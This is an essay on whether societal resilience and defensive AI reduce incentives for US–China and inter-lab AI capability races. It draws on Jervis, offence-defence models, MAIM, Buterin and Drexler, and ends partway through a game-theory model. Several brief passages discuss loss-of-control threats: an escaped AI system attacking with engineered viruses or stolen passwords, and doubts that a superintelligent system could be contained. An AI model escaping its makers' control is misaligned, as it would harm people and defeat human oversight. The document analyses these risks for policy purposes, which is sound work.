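# Societal resilience, defensive AI and the stakes of capability races

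## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

A capability race is a contest in which states or companies speed up AI development because they fear or expect that a rival will get ahead. They race to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some writers on AI policy think that strong defences against biological, cyber and informational attacks would weaken the incentive to race, because a country that could withstand most of what a rival's AI might do to it would have less to fear from the rival's lead. Others expect such defences to leave the pace of the race unchanged or to speed it up. This dispute is about how defences such as vaccines and secure software affect the incentive to race, which is a separate question from whether they are worth having.

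### Two races

The race between states is usually described as one between the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, connect it with a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) could dominate the world. A first-mover advantage is what an actor gains by reaching a capability before its rivals, and American officials talk as if it were enormous. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite the White House's AI Action Plan, which makes dominance in a global race its main goal, and Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,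 meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are right, the United States is for now responding largely to what it expects China to do.

Companies race for commercial leadership. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, because a catastrophe would hit its competitors too. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend this to 69 months. Competition already affects the labs' written promises. Miles Brundage points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025)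 that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do so.

The two races reinforce each other, since senators and lobbyists cite China when they argue for light regulation of American labs. But the races respond to different things. No lab fears that a competitor will attack the power grid, so making society better able to withstand attack gives a company little direct reason to slow down. The hopeful argument is therefore mainly about states. It applies to companies only indirectly, because governments might become less willing to exempt them from rules for the sake of beating a rival.

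### Resilience and defence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines societal resilience as the capacity of a society's systems to resist a shock or harm, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. A society resists a shock by lowering its likelihood or severity beforehand, absorbs it by keeping vital functions going while it lasts, and recovers by restoring the rest. It adapts by changing its systems so that they are less vulnerable next time. All of this happens outside the AI model, so a hospital's offline backups count as societal resilience but the refusals that a developer trains into a chatbot do not.

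In biological defence, firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous genetic sequences before they produce anything. In cyber defence, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Informational defences include software that detects and labels synthetic content, such as faked video, while a platform stays open, though Bengio and colleagues class such detection as nascent. Big Sleep is an example of defensive AI, meaning AI that prevents, detects or repairs harm. DNA screening can work with ordinary software, and some of the most useful measures, such as ventilation, stockpiles and backups, need no AI. The difference matters because only defences that depend on the newest models can raise demand for them.

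It is mostly unknown how well these measures work against AI-enabled threats, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on the effectiveness of most of them. A country's overall preparedness is also hard to measure. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into vulnerability (conditions that predispose a society to harm), coping capacity (what it can do right after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that change the odds over years). When they applied the framework to Australia, they could not say whether the country's resilience was adequate without an agreed ideal or comparable scores for other countries.

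Much also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how cheap and effective attack is compared with protection against it. A tool that helps a program's owner find a flaw also helps an attacker find it. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### The hopeful argument, link by link

The case for resilience as a brake on racing runs as follows.

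1. Defences make attacks fail, or fail often enough that nobody can count on them.
2. A rival's lead in AI therefore buys the rival less.
3. Fear of that lead falls.
4. Development slows, or a slowdown becomes easier to coordinate.

The chain starts with what strategists call deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment instead threatens to hurt the attacker afterwards. Denial does not require perfect protection. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, relies on this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), where he sets the threshold at a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail.

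For the second step, let A be the payoff from coming first in the race and B the payoff from coming second. The difference, A minus B, is the prize gap. Good defences ought to narrow it, mainly by raising B, because they keep the loser safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts a similar idea on a scale from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Decisiveness is how far a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. A race can have a huge prize gap and low decisiveness if a three-month lead hardly improves the odds. The shared harm, c, is the damage to all sides if hurried development ends in disaster. Defences may also reduce c, which would weaken the reason to wait.

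Each step in this argument can fail. Attacks may keep succeeding, for the reasons just given about biosecurity. Even if most fail, a lead may still be valuable for other purposes, such as commanding world markets. It also matters whose defences improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that attacks, or the threat of them, can hold back a developer who is rushing ahead. A leading lab that AI had made impregnable would be free of that restraint, so protecting the lab could widen its lead, even if protecting hospitals makes that lead less frightening. On balance, they think a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, and they lower the expected benefits of racing "modestly" for that reason. In their revised payoff table, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does.

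Leaders' fears about AI may not match the facts. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever its objective state. There is already some evidence that belief and reality differ. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI is small and short-lived because knowledge leaks. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable system four months later. If they are right, a lead has offered only a modest advantage for some time, yet officials still speak of a race for dominance. A government that has not noticed how small the advantage is may also fail to notice when defences reduce it further.

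The last link is perhaps the weakest. A state that no longer fears its rival's lead can slow down, but it can also carry on for profit or prestige. Several proponents of resilience do not ask for a slowdown. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to withstand whatever a rival's AI brings, and say explicitly that their plan does not aim to restrict the pace of progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, puts resilience at the centre of a strategy that also calls for continued investment in AI. The link is more promising when applied to coordination, because honest parties risk less by signing an agreement to slow down if others would gain little by cheating.

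If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a one in four chance. Real links can hold partially, so this calculation is only a reminder that an argument can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely.

### Three replies

Better protection makes faster AI development look acceptable. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) illustrates this with a climber who is bound to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher, so she falls from a greater height, and that fall may kill her. The paper is about safety measures on AI systems that keep growing more powerful, but the same thing could happen with societal defences. A government with fast vaccines and hardened networks may approve models that it would otherwise have held back. The example relies heavily on the assumption that the climber will eventually fall,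 since chalk helps a climber who reaches the top.

*Good defences need frontier models.* If only the best AI can find flaws before an attacker's AI does, every defender needs the next model, and concern for defence becomes a reason to build it faster. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) fears that well-behaved AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Tom Davidson, in the same discussion, thinks a six-month delay is tolerable because an AI takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure would both take years. Davidson's point is stronger for air filters than for software, where an attacker can use a new flaw the day it is discovered.

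*A rival may see defence as cover for attack.* In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Neighbours know that a country able to withstand retaliation is freer to strike first. Sarah Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that the problem arises because states that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst. AI makes telling them apart unusually hard. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Kreps, describe its civilian and military uses as deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

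Countries can also pursue resilience openly to win the capability race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) recommends resilience and risk management as sources of strategic advantage in a long competition. On that view, a well-protected country does not slow down, and it wins because accidents and misuse do it less damage.

### Risk compensation and moral hazard

People often confuse two explanations of why protection might encourage recklessness. Risk compensation means taking more risk because an action has become less likely to cause harm. For example, drivers whose cars have anti-lock brakes follow the car in front more closely, which gives up some of the added safety, but they would still be the ones in a crash. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears the harm. For example, a tourist with full insurance on a hire car drives it down a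 rutted track because the insurer will pay for a broken axle, even though the insurance doesn't make the damage less likely.

Risk compensation and moral hazard can both occur in a capability race. A government that secures its own grid and then tolerates faster AI development is compensating, and will itself suffer if it has misjudged the risk. A company that moves faster because the state will pay for the clean-up is an example of moral hazard. Liability law is a natural remedy for the company because it makes the company pay for the damage, but it doesn't deter a government that already bears its own losses and has decided the speed is worth them. In practice the two overlap, because a disaster that started in one country could harm others that never agreed to the risk.

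Writers on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, have had this argument for years, but they use the term "moral hazard" loosely. Tsipiras and Grant (2022), in *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?*, count at least eight different uses in that literature. Reynolds, in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, finds the general evidence inconclusive on whether the effects are real. So we can't assume that better protection will make governments or labs bolder.

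### What a rival's lead threatens

Mazarr's list of fears that could destabilise relations between the great powers includes three about a rival that pulls ahead in AI. The rival may use its AI to attack, come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, or lose control of what it has built. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot correct.

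Defences reduce these dangers very unequally. They help most against attack, where a patched network or a fast vaccine deprives the rival of something it could have used. They do almost nothing against economic dominance, since a country can have excellent disease surveillance and still buy all its AI from abroad on the seller's terms. Loss of control falls in between. If an AI system that had escaped its makers attacked people with engineered viruses or stolen passwords, the same filters and patches would help. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) argues for d/acc, the programme of speeding up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones, partly in that hope. But these defences would not bring the system back under human control. A country's own labs can also lose control as easily as its rival's, whoever is ahead, so fear of such an accident gives everyone a reason to slow down. Defences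 that ease this fear weaken that reason.

### How far each kind of evidence reaches

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. Gan sets the strength of competition between labs so that they choose to put half their computing power into research, and then works out what would slow them. The model shows that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, if labs compete in this way. It cannot show that real labs compete that hard, because it assumes they do, and Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario.

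Experiments can isolate a cause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people compete in pairs, varied how much private risk an unsafe choice could carry, and traced unsafe choices to falling behind. Its participants came mainly from South Africa and Poland, and a pair of participants is very different from a cabinet or a board of directors. Field studies, such as those of drivers with better brakes, follow people in real danger, but they also concern individuals, usually with one familiar risk.

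The Cold War provides evidence about the relevant actors, states with rivals and much to lose. But the cases are few, and much else was happening in each. They also involved weapons that analysts could count. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is hard to count, so a reassurance that worked for missiles may not work for AI. Records of deployed defences can establish whether a tool stops attacks and whether defenders need the newest models to run it. Those findings bear directly on the first step of the hopeful argument and on the reply about demand, but the records don't show whether a rival felt any calmer.

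The remaining evidence is what governments and companies say about their own reasons. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between AI and people. Such statements are the most direct evidence of motive, but talk of a race also helps anyone who wants lighter regulation, so speakers may exaggerate their fear. A government's decision to slow its AI programme to its own disadvantage, with better defences given as the reason, would be far stronger evidence.

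## Arguments from strategy: when defence calms rivals and when it alarms them

Around 1950, American advisers disagreed about whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters expected a Soviet lead to end in catastrophe, and President Truman sided with them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the dispute to illustrate a general claim that a state able to survive being cheated or attacked can wait to see what its rival does before responding. It need not match every weapon, and because it arms less, it frightens others less.

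Jervis puts this in terms of the cost of being exploited, meaning what a state suffers if it cooperates and its rival does not. In a capability race, a country that holds back and comes second is roughly in this position, so lowering the cost means raising B. He gives the example of white Rhodesians in the 1970s, many of whom would have stayed in the country if most of the others did. But if there was going to be an exodus, each wanted to leave early, because latecomers would get less for their property. A proposed guarantee of fair payment to anyone who left would have made people more likely to stay, since they would no longer lose money by leaving late.

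The parallel with AI is imperfect because the Rhodesians hurried out of fear of being late, whereas a country may also want to be first in AI for the wealth or prestige. Jervis himself came to doubt how much fear explains. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned to find Jervis arguing that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War.

Protection can also go too far. Jervis warns that if a state would lose little from a breakdown in relations, others have little leverage over its behaviour, so they grow nervous and arm. Ideally, a state loses little when a rival cheats but loses a lot if cooperation collapses for good. A country would be in roughly that position if it had vaccines ready and hospital records backed up but still needed its rival's trade and feared its retaliation. It would leave that position if it became so well protected that it no longer had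 to care what its rival did.

### Jervis's four cases

How much one side's safety threatens the other depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether rivals can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together, these two factors give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell attack from defence** | Arms races and first strikes are likely, and even peaceful states arm like aggressors. | Each side's build-up worries the other, but both can be fairly secure at once. |
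| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone and get warning of an attack, but aggression may still succeed. | Aggression rarely pays, and peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

"Advantage" covers both cost and timing. Cost is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on attack, and it matters most in arms races. If offsetting a dollar takes 50 cents and one side adds $100 million of weapons, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the additions keep shrinking, approaching a total of $200 million. If it took $1.50 to offset each dollar, every response would be larger than the last. Timing is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, and it matters most in a crisis. A defence can improve the cost balance but add pressure to strike early. Cheap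 patching makes it easier to keep up with an attacker, but it may soon make a secret stock of software flaws worthless, which tempts its owner to use it early.

Air filters, ventilation and vaccine stockpiles belong in the bottom row of the table. They resemble fortifications, Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon, because nobody can use them to attack across a border. Which column they belong in depends on whether they can keep up with engineered diseases, and the little evidence available suggests that attackers are ahead for now.

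AI that finds software flaws belongs in the top row, because attackers can use it too. Only repairing the flaws is plainly defensive. A government could publish its patches, but a rival would still wonder how many flaws it had kept secret. AI that designs vaccines raises a similar worry if it could also be used to make viruses deadlier. Bengio and colleagues warn that building AI for defence may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in unpredictable ways. Frontier models can do all of these jobs, so a rival learns very little about a country's intentions from seeing it build one.

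Even plain fortifications can alarm other countries. Jervis cites the German foreign minister's remark in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could no longer come to their aid, and would change their policies. In 1973 Egypt could attack Israel only because anti-aircraft missiles covered its troops. Similarly, a country whose power grid could withstand a cyberattack would be freer to launch one. The problem is acute under nuclear deterrence, because a missile shield over a country's cities weakens its rival's ability to retaliate.

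Leaders also have to notice that defence has the advantage. Jervis thinks the early 1900s would have been the safest of the four cases if governments had understood how much machine guns and trenches favoured defence. But they expected quick victories, so they planned to attack first.

Another difficulty in applying Jervis's theory to AI is that it explains why states buy arms, while AI also has civilian uses. A state that feels secure can buy fewer tanks because tanks are of little use for anything else, but it still has reason to develop AI that writes software and designs drugs. The theory therefore gives a better reason to expect restraint in AI weapons than to expect slower development of AI.

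Jervis's argument is also less reassuring about economic dominance than it was in 1978. He expected states that could not use force to rely more on other kinds of pressure, but thought these were rarely strong enough to threaten a major power's vital interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if nobody agreed to slow down. If most of the resulting growth went to one country, it could become rich enough to overcome a rival's defensive advantage. For example, if an attacker must spend $3 for every $1 the defender spends, a country is protected against a rival with the same budget, but not against one with four times as much. States therefore fear a rival's economic lead partly because it could threaten their security later.

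### When both sides invest more

In software, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may change as AI improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. They measure the balance by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment an attacker needs for a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means that attack is easier. If the defender has spent $10 million, the ratio is 2 when the attacker needs $5 million and 0.5 when the attacker needs $20 million.

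Garfinkel and Dafoe let this ratio vary with the amount invested, whereas some earlier writers treated it as fixed. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, further investment helps the attacker when both sides have invested little and helps the defender when both have invested a lot.

In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, and each side, working separately, has the same chance of finding any given one. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. It can expect to have nine of these if both sides find 10% of the flaws, 25 if both find 50%, nine again at 90%, and about one at 99%. Early on, extra effort mostly turns up flaws that the other side has missed, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call gap exploitation. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so few gaps are left. They suggest that the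 Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940, might have held up better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much, because France could have extended it.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes defence will slow the race. A government has more to fear at the 50% stage than at 10%, which gives it a defensive reason to want the next model sooner. If its existing models can find the flaws that matter, it could instead run them for longer and on more code, which would close gaps without speeding up development.

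Organisations within a country are also at different stages. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that large technology firms will pay heavily to stay at the frontier of cyber defence, but even organisations that rely on those firms' products often have enough software of their own to need separate investment. An attacker can ignore the technology firm and go after a hospital or a water company. A rival's lead in AI would become much less frightening only if even the weakest important systems were well defended, which is much harder to achieve than good defence on average.

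Heavy investment in defensive AI may create its own weakness. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race in which hostile AI can undermine defensive AI as well as attack the systems it protects. The model uses the ratio of an attacker's gain from a little more AI to a defender's. Part of this ratio is |δ′(a)|d / δ(a), where d is the defender's investment in AI, a is the attacker's, and δ(a) is how effective defensive AI remains once the attacker has invested a. This part is zero when d is zero and grows with d, because a defence that relies heavily on AI gives the attacker more to undermine. This doesn't contradict Garfinkel and Dafoe, because it concerns the return on further investment, not the overall level of safety. A well-protected country could still find that its rival gained more from each further investment.

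Partial progress on defence could even leave everyone worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes a large arsenal and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and limited. That result is hard to accept for biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic could start quickly and be impossible to limit. The finding that a moderate attack advantage is worst is more plausible. Defences that made AI attacks harder, but still worth attempting, might lead both sides to spend more on military AI.

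### Sabotage or resilience

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that great powers deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. A state that saw a rival trying to gain one would disable the project, perhaps by secretly degrading training runs or, at the extreme, by physically attacking data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also proposed that states work to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive.

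If the threat of sabotage worked, it would remove much of the reason to race, since a country that pulled far ahead would lose its lead. Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, thinks it would fail. Neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack. This last objection is especially damaging because it means the threat might reward speed and secrecy.

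Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The first is restraint and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate anyone. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough.

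*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest (2026), explains why such promises are difficult. A state makes them while it is constrained, but they have to hold after AI has made it far more powerful, when it may lose little by breaking them. Its leaders or their aims may also have changed by then. Patell and Guest think modest reassurance could still help, because a rival is likely to be unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance, and may need only enough reassurance to keep it from starting a war.

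The second element is intelligence, which means knowing how far AI programmes in China and elsewhere have got, spotting misuse or loss of control early, and working out who is behind an attack. The third is continued investment in AI, so that the United States does not fall decisively behind and act out of desperation. The fourth and most important is resilience. This means dispersing, hiding and hardening the AI industry's facilities, and strengthening infrastructure, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training across society. An attacker could then never be sure of escaping retaliation.

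These elements partly conflict. If the United States hides its data centres so that China cannot destroy them, China will know less about American progress. If China does the same, the intelligence that Mazarr wants will be harder to collect. Each country could then fear what the other is doing in secret instead of fearing a first strike.

Resilient Equilibrium also depends on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps. He thinks progress will be uneven because biology and strategy are too complicated for intelligence alone to master quickly, scientific discoveries need testing, and factories take time to build. If so, no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. But Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change everything by forcing one or both sides to face the prospect of strategic defeat.

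It is hard to say how much of the calm between rivals would come from resilience, because the pace of AI progress also matters. If progress is slow and patchy, neither side has much reason for a preventive war, even if defences are mediocre. If one country's AI improves explosively, its rival has strong reason to consider one, and defences built against known threats may not reassure it. Resilience would make the most difference between these extremes, when one country's lead is large enough to frighten its rival but too small to defeat the rival's defences.

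Mazarr's plan probably does reduce the risk of preventive war. A dispersed AI industry is a poor target, and a government that expects to survive a rival's new capabilities has less reason to risk a strike. But the danger may already be small. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, although they think an evident intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improved itself, could change that. They add that disbelief in superintelligence makes war less likely but could also lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of it.

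The effect on the speed of the race is much less clear. Two countries that each want to stay roughly level can both slow down if they can see each other doing it. But they cannot both stay ahead, and Mazarr notes that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can remain there. Because his plan includes continued investment, Resilient Equilibrium is better understood as a way to make a continuing race less dangerous. It could slow the race indirectly if governments felt safer and stopped treating every new Chinese or American model as an emergency, but the plan does not require that.

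Loss of control is a problem for both proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count a rival's losing control of its AI as a reason for sabotage, and a promise about the rival's intentions would not remove that reason. Mazarr includes alignment and control in his resilience programme, and secure networks might contain a fairly weak system that escaped. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone could contain a superintelligent system, and think the only chance would be to stop it before it became superintelligent. A state that agreed with them would get little reassurance from a rival's promises or from its own backups.

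### Buterin: build the defences first

Buterin set out his programme of defensive acceleration in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and returned to it in *d/acc* in 2025. The programme covers defensive technologies in physical security, biology, computing and information. He also wants these technologies to spread power around. He expects a world that favours attack to bring either repeated catastrophes or the permanent rule of someone who offers protection from them.

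He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks, and most buildings filter their air. When a new virus appears, people update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough for the disease to die out. Nobody has to know who released the virus or predict its exact design. The example is persuasive because filters work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. Computer security has few equivalents, though carefully verified software comes close.

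Buterin opposes simply slowing down because he thinks restraint is unstable, with the advantage going to whoever cheats most while plausibly denying it. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, citing nuclear non-proliferation. Better defences would weaken his objection to restraint, since cheaters would gain less.

Buterin's insistence on decentralisation has an advantage for rivals that he doesn't stress. Public vaccine instructions that any modern clinic could follow would protect people in Beijing as well as in Boston, so neither the Chinese nor the American government would gain the one-sided safety that worried Jervis. Sharing tools that find software flaws does less good, because attackers can use them too.

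A sudden leap by one actor would be the hardest case. Defences that depend on millions of people installing filters and updating software take years to spread, and a laboratory or army that pulled far ahead might find attacks nobody had prepared for. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from people who expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that speeding up good technologies would not be enough on that schedule, and that governments would also have to slow dangerous ones.

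He largely accepts the point. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a disaster. This would give those owners a strong reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

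In the emergency that worries his critics most, Buterin would rely on a slowdown rather than on defences to ease the race, and the slowdown would bind only those who used the controlled chips. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligence, and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety rules.

### Drexler: compete now, turn to defence later

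Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to make defence possible on an enormous scale. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that advanced AI could design and build enough defensive systems to overwhelm a smaller offensive force, so defence would not require weapons that inherently favour the defender. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument that a defender who can cover everything gains the advantage, with AI supplying the labour. States would also use AI to verify what others had deployed.

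Drexler thinks this could move the world from the most dangerous of Jervis's cases to the safest. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he gives illustrative payoffs in which two states that cooperate on defence each get 95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both seek domination, each gets an uncertain result between −100 and 100. Drexler concludes that well-informed states that trusted each other would cooperate, since victory is worth only slightly more than a shared peace.

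On those numbers alone, though, a state that expected to play only once would seek domination. It would get 100 instead of 95 against a cooperative rival, and would face a gamble instead of a certain −100 against a hostile one. The defences therefore have to make a bid for domination likely to fail. If a failed bid then left the aggressor with 50, cooperating with a cooperative rival would be clearly better.

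Such defences would also have to look defensive to a suspicious rival. Patell and Guest examine Drexler's 1987 proposal for "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be confident that the restrictions were real and that nobody was building unrestricted replacements. The shields would have to make up most of the arsenal, and neither side could have a way to trick them into firing or holding fire. A simple limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace, would be easier to trust than a system that had to decide whether a war had begun. But AI that helps with science in general could invent new weapons outside the scheme, and verifying the shields would not show what laboratories were working on.

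The timing of Drexler's proposal matters most for the race. He considers it unrealistic to reverse current policies, so he wants states to prepare plans now and turn to defence late, when the dangers have become obvious. Skills and factories built for competition would then be used for defence. This offers a possible way to end a race but gives states no reason to slow down. It also requires the leading state to stop trying to win just as it seems to be succeeding. Drexler expects lasting uncertainty about who would win to keep both sides interested in turning to defence, and warns that if one side ever became confident of victory, the other might strike first.

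Drexler would also let a state press a reluctant rival towards cooperation. If the rival understood that mutual security was feasible and still refused, he would treat the refusal as a sign of possible hostile intent. But Jervis argues that states tend to underestimate how much they threaten others, so they often mistake a frightened rival for an aggressive one.

### Resilience as a way to win

Mazarr and Drexler hope that safety will give rivals less to fight over. Another RAND researcher, Jackson, recommends resilience because it helps a country win the AI competition. He divides that competition into five contests: developing the technology, using it in the economy, using it for military power, dominating the global market and managing large-scale risks. He describes the race to advanced AI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries collect the benefits of AI and suffer the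 harm from its accidents and misuse.

In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose losses from accidents are 5% lower than the winner's eventually overtakes it despite starting later. Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the winner loses 95 to accidents. The winner gains 5 a year. The runner-up loses 90.25 and gains 9.75, so if it starts three years late, it catches up a little over six years after the winner began. If the winner lost only 20 to accidents, a runner-up with the same 5% advantage would catch up after 243 years. Resilience therefore gives a large competitive advantage only when AI does almost as much harm as good, or more.

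Where that condition holds, Jackson's argument partly supports the hopeful view, because coming second is less of a disaster and the prize gap is therefore smaller. But Jackson expects the country that comes first to have a short monopoly and large debts, so it may hurry to collect as much net benefit as possible before others catch up. Good defences would let it deploy AI more widely in that time.

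Rivals who competed over resilience could still benefit each other. A country that kept its own AI accidents from spreading would protect its neighbours, and better disease surveillance in one country gives others warning. There is little sign of such competition yet. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's recent plans treat the ability to manage AI risk as a source of national advantage.

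If governments did come to see it that way, they would have a reason to keep their best methods secret. A country that found a reliable way to contain runaway AI agents would lose its advantage by publishing it. But if it kept the method secret, an accident in its rival's banks might spread to its own.

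## A two-country game: a smaller prize and a smaller harm pull in opposite directions

Good defences can make a country less afraid of coming second, which is a reason to slow down, but also less afraid of a disaster caused by hurrying, which is a reason to speed up. The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is simple enough to compare these effects by hand.

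In the game, two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will get AGI first, whatever they choose. Neither country can stop AGI from arriving, so holding back means developing it at the baseline pace.

The outcome depends on the payoffs for coming first (A) and second (B), the harm both countries suffer if at least one accelerates (c), and the chance that a country holding back still comes first when its rival accelerates (x). B is positive because the country that comes second can still adopt the technology later. The harm c covers loss of control, the use of AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and instability between great powers. The chance x is below 0.5 because the two countries would have equal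 chances if they moved at the same pace.

Each country's expected payoff is then as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Suppose the rival holds back. A country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the harm. So it accelerates if

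(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the temptation to race. If x is 0.3, accelerating raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so a prize gap of 80 produces a temptation of 16.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country will suffer c whether or not it accelerates too, so c doesn't affect its decision. Accelerating raises its chance of coming first from x to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is always positive, so accelerating is always the best reply.

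If the temptation is greater than c, both countries accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

If c is greater than the temptation, a country that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is stable too, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, because the military power that makes the prize attractive also makes the race extremely dangerous.

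### Why proportions matter

Abraham and colleagues do not discuss societal resilience, so the application of their model to it here, including the numbers, is not theirs.

Besides raising B, defences may lower A, because the winner has less to gain by attacking or coercing a well-protected rival. Dividing both sides of the condition by the prize gap shows how these changes combine with a smaller c. Mutual restraint is stable if

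c / (A − B) > 0.5 − x.

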